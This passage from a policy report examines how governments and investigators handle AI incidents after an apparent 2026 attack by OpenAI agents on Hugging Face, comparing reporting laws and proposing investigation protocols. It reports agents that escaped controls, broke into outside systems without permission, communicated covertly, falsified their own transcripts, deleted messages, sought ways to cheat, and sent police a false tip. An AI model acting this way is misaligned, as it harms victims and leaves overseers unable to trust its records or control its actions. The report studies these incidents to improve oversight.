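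The investigators had something at stake too. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. Its team worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and says this affected some of its choices in drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions. The team stands by its conclusions. It also argues that involving outsiders early is very valuable and that companies that do so voluntarily need encouragement.

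The findings give some support to that argument. The third visit produced the most embarrassing results, including the falsified records, and it happened only because OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them four times as many transcripts. A company that wanted a whitewash would have stopped after the first visit, when the investigators had too little data to conclude anything.

But the same history shows how much the investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Whatever the law required OpenAI to tell the government, the visits were voluntary, and the company could have ended them on 31 July. Without the third invitation, the METR team's report would have relied on transcripts that covered less than a third of the attack. Some people have proposed an investigator with legal powers, who would not need to be invited.

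## Rules for reporting AI incidents to governments

An investigator with legal powers would still need to know that an incident had happened, and governments depend mainly on AI companies to tell them. The EU and California already require developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires such reports, but three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026.

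| Rules | What a developer reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State emergency office; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
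| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| US federal practices | Control incidents | None that binds | Government, affected parties and the public |

The EU's first duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must report without "undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The Act doesn't define "undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

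The second duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and is stricter about evidence. The company must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the EU has postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start of a related duty, which requires some organisations to assess how their high-risk systems affect people's rights. The reporting duty will probably have little effect before then.

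### Below California's threshold

California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research group on AI policy. The wording of SB 53 makes their answer easy to understand. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this causes death or injury.
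2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

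OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody. The damage to Hugging Face, which lost credentials, private code and a small amount of customer data, was far less than $1 billion. That leaves the part of the definition about deception. Agents had taken over one of OpenAI's internal services, and some had falsified entries in their own transcripts during a test of hacking, not of deception. However, the outside investigators thought the falsified entries were meant for an imagined grader rather than for people. OpenAI could also argue that crude forgeries don't show a higher risk of catastrophe. This part of the definition is vague enough for a company to decide either way, and the state will often hear only about the cases the company thinks qualify.

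Fischer and Presta say that no AI breakout has clearly met the definition. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so an identical attack in January 2027 would probably fall below their thresholds too, and their shorter deadline would make no difference. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI rules elsewhere, and the New York and Illinois laws are an early example.

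California had considered a wider rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as an incident, provided this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. That wording would at least have given officials a reason to ask about the attack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to leave the hack outside the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

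### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. They disagree partly about the harm. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
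- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably did none of these. They link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), but its introduction describes the attack as reportable and adds that future ones may not be.

The customer data may be the best argument that OpenAI was required to report the attack. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so if the data identified people, the attack may have led to a breach of the laws that protect that right. The Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

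The other disagreement is about testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report in which Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

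The comparison makes sense as policy, since an attack does its victims the same harm whether or not the model was for sale. It is less convincing as law, because the exemption depends on whether the model was on the market, not on what the model did. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, so OpenAI would have a strong argument if it contested the point. The Commission may have another route. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but the same exemption may also block that argument.

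The uncertainty has mattered more for incidents that OpenAI did not report. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

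Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Its headline goes too far in implying that OpenAI broke the rules, because the article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to be reportable.

### What the AI Office did

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also set up a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, so it doesn't depend entirely on the companies to report what went wrong.

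OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after several attacks by out-of-control AI systems. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a panel of scientific advisers the same day that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) lists the other two topics as outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. It is unclear whether the questions about the attacks were part of the August requests or came later, since Stanciuc dates them to October.

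Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Fischer and Presta call this an investigation. But in December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to Uuk's newsletter, by late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

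Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also test a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, or order the developer to withdraw the model from the market. These are much stronger powers than the outside investigators had at OpenAI, but the Commission had not yet used them on either company.

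Other authorities can obtain company records without an AI law. Bot Mutiny lists reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the case has no merit. If the case goes ahead, the non-profit may be able to obtain documents that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to give the state.

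### The federal practices

The US standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which uses a much wider definition than the state laws. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.

They define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, and the incident can happen during development, testing or use, whether or not it affects anyone outside. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

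The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies as a control incident. Several of the earlier events at OpenAI probably do too, such as the unauthorised messages and internet access that staff noticed in late May and again on 27 June. An escape attempt stopped by a firewall would probably be a near miss. The definition leaves out agents that follow an attacker's orders, such as instructions hidden in a web page, because the three agencies treat the result as instructed.

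The NSA's press release of 20 October gives a narrower definition, in which an agent's actions must have "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police arguably counts under the full definition, because the model invented a witness, which its operator had surely not wanted. Under the press release's definition, a company could leave the tip unreported, because the police system had flagged it as spam and investigators never saw it.

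The ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Companies should give agents only the access they need and route any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them. This would help when a victim notices an incident first, as Hugging Face did.

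The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. This can conflict with an earlier recommendation for single-use infrastructure, which makes it harder for agents to leave each other messages. If a company deletes a machine after each run, it also deletes any records it hasn't copied elsewhere. The outside investigators estimated that restarts alone had wiped 3% to 4% of the activity from OpenAI's transcripts. The fourth practice, to validate and secure the monitors, also protects the evidence, since some agents had tried to delete messages and others had faked entries.

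The last three practices separate the people a company should tell into affected parties, government and the public. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, makes a related distinction between reporting and information sharing. A report is a formal notice to a designated authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Treating the three groups separately is useful because they need different things. A victim such as the Medicare portal needs a quick warning, while the public can wait until the weakness is fixed.

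A company can ignore all ten practices without breaking the law. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but the accord does not legally require them to report incidents.

### How wide should the trigger be?

The best argument for a wider trigger is that regulators could hear of a problem before it does serious harm. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to a case of agents behaving much as others had about a month earlier, when staff first saw them communicating and reaching the internet without permission. If the June case had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

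Such a report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, and they would probably have shown as little concern in a report. Still, someone would have had to describe the event to an outsider, who could have asked why the test was continuing.

The deadlines hardly matter for the attack itself. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it said so publicly the next day, sooner than even a 72-hour rule would have required. A deadline would have mattered more for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took a month to report to the Australian government.

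Reporting rules that leave out tests would exclude most of the serious incidents known so far, including the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases. GovAI therefore wants mandatory reporting to cover training, testing and internal use, as well as near misses. SB 53 covers internal use in principle, but only for its four kinds of incident.

The main argument against a broad reporting rule is that it would produce too many trivial reports. Anthropic searched its records and flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, but found nothing as severe as the incidents it already knew about. A rule that made internet access reportable would send a small government office more reports than it could handle.

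Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, warns that a narrow definition of an incident misses threats and a wide one creates needless work. A complicated definition takes time to apply while the harm continues. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal with the same wording, would count as an incident any event that weakens a claim in the developer's own security case for a model. This definition would be only as good as the claims the developer chose to make.

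A severity scale would help a regulator read the worst reports first. The federal practices tell companies to develop one, but leave a common scale to future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies could rate the same event differently. They could also count it differently, since the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages without permission could count as one incident or 1,200.

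Companies also worry that a report to a regulator could help someone who sues them, or expose weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. These are good reasons to keep some reports confidential, at least at first, but weaker reasons not to report at all, because a regulator can receive technical details without publishing them. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Without some protection, a broad reporting trigger would give companies another reason not to look closely at their own logs.

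### How much the public would learn

Most of these rules are designed to inform officials. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. If no incident meets the definition, the summary may list none, and some readers will take that as evidence that the models are safe. The law makes the office responsible for reviewing reports but gives it no specific power to demand an agent's transcripts.

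The EU has greater powers to obtain evidence but doesn't have to publish what it obtains. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident, nor do they require developers to routinely share with each other what they learned. The public has heard about recent incidents from the companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

Even so, having a regulator has already added a little public evidence. When journalists asked the Commission about the RubyGems incident, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. In California, reporters could find out only that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold.

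The Commission's question about the number of incidents may produce the most useful figure. If the Commission publishes the answers, outsiders will have a count that does not depend only on what each company chose to announce. They would still need to know how each company defined an incident, how thoroughly it searched, and how many test runs it carried out.

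## What AI oversight could prepare in advance

AI companies now have to report some incidents, but the rules on what happens next are thin. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws don't say what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. Researchers in other emergencies did better when they had settled such things beforehand. The table puts the five questions for judging a rapid result to seven cases:

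| Case | Who saw the raw data? | Method fixed first? | Denominator? | Who could correct it? | Producers' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara survey | The team, though it published the key counts | Unclear | Yes | Statisticians, within two weeks | Reputation |
| Surgisphere | The company | Nobody could tell | Claimed | Outsiders, in 13 days | The business |
| RECOVERY | Its statisticians and monitoring committee | Mostly | Yes | The committee, during the trial | Academic credit |
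| Pacific heatwave | Climate scientists | Mostly, but changed for this event | Yes | Other climate scientists | Support for cutting emissions |
| Vaccine Safety Datalink | The CDC and its partners | Yes | Yes | The same researchers | Agencies recommend the vaccines |
| AI Incident Database | Usually only the companies | Editing rules, since revised | No | Editors and readers | Donations |
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry | Three investigators, for six days | Seven agreed questions | Partly withheld | METR, while OpenAI let it in | Good relations with AI companies |

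Everyone who produced evidence had something at stake, so that alone is a poor reason to dismiss a result. RECOVERY and the Datalink stand out because their methods were fixed early and their patient numbers were known. Among the AI cases, METR's inquiry came closest to this, but it depended on OpenAI's permission.

### Where the comparison with a pandemic fails

COVID-19 patients were in thousands of hospitals, so no institution could keep the evidence to itself. But the evidence about an escaped agent is usually on one company's servers. It often concerns a model that nobody else has, or that nobody can run any more, as with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

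Open-weight models create the opposite problem, because their developers can't see what other people do with them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. After such an attack, the evidence would be scattered among the victims, and no company would have a full set of transcripts.

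AI incidents also rarely resemble each other closely. RECOVERY compared thousands of people with the same disease. By contrast, METR's May 2026 collection of 44 incidents includes escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide the evidence, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those cases are too different for an average over them to mean much.

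AI investigators have one advantage over people studying an epidemic, which nobody can rerun. A developer that still has the model can put it back in the same situation a thousand times and change one thing. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 60 of 1,000 runs with an impossible task and in 5 of 1,000 with a possible one. That difference is far too large to be chance, so engineers would know to look for broken tasks.

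Unlike a virus, an AI agent can also tamper with the evidence. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR's team examined. Matias and Zhang argue that training gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, is less alarmed about current models, because agents left plenty of evidence in the recent incidents and still seem fairly bad at hiding things from human reviewers. However, this assessment is based only on agents that were caught, so it may underestimate how well agents can hide misbehaviour.

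Some findings are dangerous to publish. When scientists released the coronavirus genome in January 2020, laboratories everywhere could start on tests and vaccines. But a complete account of an AI agent's break-in may contain a working method for breaking into common software that thousands of companies haven't patched yet.

Medicine also had agreed measures, such as deaths within 28 days. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries about asking outsiders to "verify" safety claims that nobody yet knows how to test, and wants the evidence made public.

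### Proposals so far

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations. The first two would widen what companies must report, to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The other five concern what happens around a report:

- independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
- rules on which data developers must preserve
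- trials of legal protection for candid, early reports
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out and that other companies learn from them

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill by Gottheimer and Lawler that would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Identification would help a company pick out the agents that behave normally on its network, but it would help less against an agent using stolen credentials, which has no reason to identify itself honestly.

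NIST is at an earlier stage. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, IR 8621, on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides from the workshop describe two planned workstreams, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. The Hugging Face attack would belong mainly in the second, but its victim needed the kind of help that cybersecurity responders already give.

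### Records that agents can't rewrite

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators don't have to rely on what people remember. The AI equivalent is a log that agents can't alter, kept on machines they can't reach. One way to protect the log is to have a program calculate a short code, called a hash, for each new entry from the entry and the code before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes stop matching. The company also sends the latest code to an outsider every hour, so nobody inside can secretly recalculate the codes.

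This would reveal changes made to entries after they were recorded, but it would not have exposed the entries that OpenAI's agents faked, because those were false from the start. To detect such entries, investigators need a second record to compare with the first, such as the traffic log of the gateway between the agents and the internet. Rein wants companies to treat agents' transcripts as untrusted and the systems that record them as critical to security.

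A company needs to decide to keep records before an incident happens. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, after the attack a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, but such an instruction can't recover what a restart has already wiped. It would also be safer to keep records for at least two years. Anthropic took about seven months to recognise the unauthorised access of January 2026, so deleting records after six months could have erased the evidence before anyone looked.

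Storing transcripts costs little by these companies' standards. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged one megabyte each, keeping them at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $9,600 a month. Privacy is a better reason than cost to hesitate, since users' conversations can contain almost anything. A retention rule could begin with training runs and internal tests, where most of the serious incidents have happened and there are few or no customer conversations to protect.

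### Access agreed in advance

The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient within ten days of work starting on its protocol, partly because British hospitals already belonged to a research network. After OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it took nine days to agree on terms with outside investigators and another seventeen to give them a nearly complete set of transcripts. A standing agreement could have avoided most of the first delay and probably some of the second. It would specify who investigates, which records they get and how soon, and what the company may remove from their report.

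Existing terms are sometimes much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. But a veto is harmful even if companies rarely use it, because readers can't know how many critical reviews were blocked.

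Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators in companies permanently, with the same access as employees. It argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to do this work itself, so it isn't neutral.

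Placing evaluators in a company's offices for months would mostly require staff time and security checks, with some risk that secrets leak. The evaluators may also start to think like the company's employees. METR's team worried about its relations with companies after only six days on site. Rotating the evaluators and publishing their terms would help, but the company could still remove them.

### Protocols with fixed triggers

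The Datalink's researchers fixed their threshold for a signal before they searched the records, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether a result was worrying enough. GovAI wants investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents, which leaves that decision open. An AI protocol could require an investigation when:

- an agent enters someone else's system without permission
- an agent alters its own records or disables a monitor
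- staff see the same uninstructed behaviour a second time

The last rule would have applied at OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That is weak evidence for the rule, because anyone can write a rule that fits an incident they already know about.

The protocol should also set out in advance the questions investigators will try to answer. METR's July outline includes some that the inquiry at OpenAI left out, such as whether training had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigation, the company would also retrain a model without some of that data. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could come first to establish basic facts.

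False alarms are the main ongoing burden. If the triggers went off 50 times a year and two people spent a week on each first check, the checks would take 100 working weeks, or about two full-time jobs. A fixed plan may also fit the next incident badly, as the rules for studying heatwaves did in 2021. Investigators should be free to depart from the plan, provided they report the departure and, where they can, the result of following the original plan. A plan that allows such departures is still better than letting the company choose the questions.

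### Dated first reports

Preprint servers show the date of each version, so readers can see what researchers knew and when. Companies could date each version of their incident reports in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that when quick reporting would interfere with repairs, a company should first send a simple notice and give the details later. It also points out that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, and that officials often won't know what else to ask until after a serious incident.

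According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force also said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between companies to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it is unclear how they use it.

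A first notice takes a few hours of work and is sometimes embarrassing. Companies can reasonably object that early facts are often wrong and that journalists will keep repeating them. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, needed correcting. Companies can reduce this risk by leaving the agents' motives out of the first notice and warning that the count of agents may rise. Later versions should keep the old figures visible.

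### A second team with the raw records

RECOVERY had two statisticians run each analysis separately, and Carlisle often needed individual patients' records to find false data. Both are good reasons to let a second team examine an agent's transcripts, starting with those behind the most important findings and a random sample of the other findings.

The second team should use a different AI model for the reading, since two teams using the same model may make the same mistakes. METR's inquiry used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. A full repeat might cost about the same, but a 10% sample would cost around $40,000 at that rate.

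Giving more people access creates more ways for secrets to leak, and attackers target outside groups too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. The second team could therefore work on the company's premises, where nobody can copy the records. This would reassure the public less than open data would, but it would give the team more access than Surgisphere's reviewers had.

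### Usage figures

For AI agents, the equivalent of vaccine doses might be the number of runs or hours, listed separately for agents that can reach the internet, use passwords or spend money. Matias and Zhang argue that a model's training computation is a poor guide to the risks of such agents, and that autonomy, tools and where people use the agent matter more.

Anthropic's July review found that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations in 141,006 test runs, or about two organisations per 100,000 runs. This rate is more informative than the count alone, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000, and the review missed some runs.

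Companies should also say how many runs they searched. Suppose one company reports ten incidents in 5 million runs and another reports two in 100,000. The second company's rate looks ten times as high. But if the first company searched only a tenth of its runs, it found ten incidents in 500,000, which is the same rate as the second company's.

GovAI's list surprisingly has no recommendation on usage figures. Collecting them should take little extra work, because companies need to keep track of their computing anyway. Companies may refuse to publish exact numbers, as OpenAI did with its count of agents, because the numbers could help competitors estimate the size of a project. A range such as "100,000 to 200,000 runs" would reveal less and still let analysts estimate the rate to within a factor of two.

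### Protection for candid reports

US pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator usually imposes no penalty. McGregor wants AI companies to develop the same blameless culture, in which the first failure is a chance to learn. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency as one of the main design questions.

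IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from lawsuits that arise from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond, which developers pay when they join and get back in stages if they report in good faith. A company that stayed silent would lose money, which might partly offset its fear of being sued. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that those that search hardest for problems don't look the worst.

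This protection might harm victims, who already get limited help from the criminal law. Fischer and Presta note that the US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is difficult when an AI system acted by itself. The law should therefore protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A victim could still sue using its own logs and other evidence, and a company that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection. Some companies would probably still not report, so GovAI's idea of a pilot is sensible.

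### Money for public databases

The AI Incident Database depends on donations and a few people, so it could shut down as the COVID Tracking Project did. Eight staff at $150,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year. By comparison, METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

Public databases matter most for incidents outside the largest companies, where there may be no corporate investigation. Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that run agents, and an easier way to file them. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, had already criticized the US for having no coordinated policy for compiling incidents. McGregor points to a June 2026 bill, H.R. 9333, that would define the main terms and open a path to federal reporting.

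Federal money would risk federal interference, as the blocked FDA vaccine studies show. Grants from several funders, each for five years or so, would make it harder for any one funder to close a database or change its contents. The AI Incident Database also lets anyone download a complete copy, so at least the existing entries would survive.

### Who should investigate?

| | Invited researchers | Regulator | Public board |
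|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR at OpenAI | EU AI Office | US transport safety board (NTSB) |
| Can demand evidence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can fine the company | No | Yes | No |
| Who can stop the inquiry | The company | Officials or courts | The board, courts or Congress |
| Publication | The company can remove details | Little duty to publish | Public report |

Researchers invited by a company can start quickly and often know the technology best, but they have to stop if the company tells them to. A regulator can require the company to cooperate, but a company facing a fine has good reason to answer through its lawyers. An investigation board that can't punish anyone may get franker answers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates crashes and recommends changes, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

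Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena have called for a federal body on this model. It could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden on companies, it would investigate only when clear triggers are met, limit its inquiry to the incident and protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority, so companies wouldn't face overlapping inquiries.

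The US has already lost a similar board that investigated hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 under an executive order, with members from government and industry but no power to demand evidence. In 2024 it published a harsh report on security failures at Microsoft. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then examining Chinese hacking of US phone companies, and it never published its findings from that investigation. Some members had also worked for technology companies, which made conflicts of interest hard to avoid.

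In November 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a new attempt in Congress to create such a board. A board that Congress creates by law is harder to abolish than one created by executive order, but it also needs fixed terms for members, its own budget and the power to demand records. Even these may not be enough, since the White House removed Alvin Brown from the NTSB in May 2025, before his term ended.

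A new board would take years to gain experience, so the three kinds of investigator will probably have to work together. Invited researchers could establish the first facts, the regulator could step in if the company withheld records, and the board could take over the search for causes.

### An invented incident, from the first hour to day 90

Suppose all these preparations are in place. A developer is testing 2,000 agents on purchasing software. Forty of them find a password in public code, enter a hospital supplier's ordering system and change some orders.

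| Time | Who does what | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | A monitor flags a strange login. The engineer on call stops every run, leaves the machines intact and copies the logs | Nothing |
| Day 1 | The developer phones the supplier and alerts the board. The supplier changes the password and checks its orders | Nothing, unless hospitals need a warning |
| Day 3 | The developer notifies regulators and publishes a first report | The date, the kind of system and "at least 12 agents" |
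| Day 5 | The board and outside researchers arrive under the standing agreement and test whether the records are complete | The board's questions |
| Day 10 | The investigators publish basic facts | 40 agents out of 2,000, with the earlier figure still visible |
| Day 30 | A second team compares the transcripts with the supplier's logs | What happened and how reliable the records are |
| Day 60 | Investigators rerun the model under different conditions | Urgent advice for other developers, if there is any |
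| Day 90 | The board publishes its report, and the developer publishes a repair plan | Probable causes, remaining doubts and dates for repairs |

The plan for the first hour is optimistic. In a case Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The engineer also needs permission to stop an expensive test without first finding a manager.

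On day 1 the supplier needs to know which orders to check, but not yet why the agents changed them. If a hospital might receive the wrong drugs, the supplier has to warn it immediately, even if the developer's lawyers are worried about publicity. The day 3 count of 12 agents is too low because the developer has searched only for the stolen password, and some agents passed their access to others under a different name. Reporting "at least 12" makes the later correction less embarrassing.

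By day 30 the second team has picked 200 of the agents' actions at random from the transcripts and looked for each one in the supplier's logs. If every action matches, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the recorded actions are false. This check doesn't reveal actions that are missing from the transcripts, so the team also has to take actions from the supplier's logs and look for them in the transcripts.

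Investigators do the reruns on a copy of the supplier's system so that nobody else gets hurt. The model uses the password in 20 of 1,000 runs with its original instructions, and in 4 of 1,000 when the instructions forbid using any account it wasn't given. The new instruction clearly helps, but four failures are too many to rely on it alone. The repair plan should also keep the agents off the open internet, and the board should check six months later that the developer has done this.

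The board can publish those numbers without naming the supplier or printing the password. It might withhold the method the agents used to share access until other developers have fixed the same weakness, but it should say so and give a date for publishing the rest. If the causes are still uncertain on day 90, the board should state that in the report, and the investigation can continue.

All these dates count from when the monitor detects the login. If it misses the login and someone finds it in the logs 72 days later, as happened with the false police tip in Philadelphia, the final report appears 162 days after the break-in. By then the hospitals will have spent more than ten weeks receiving supplies from orders that nobody had checked.
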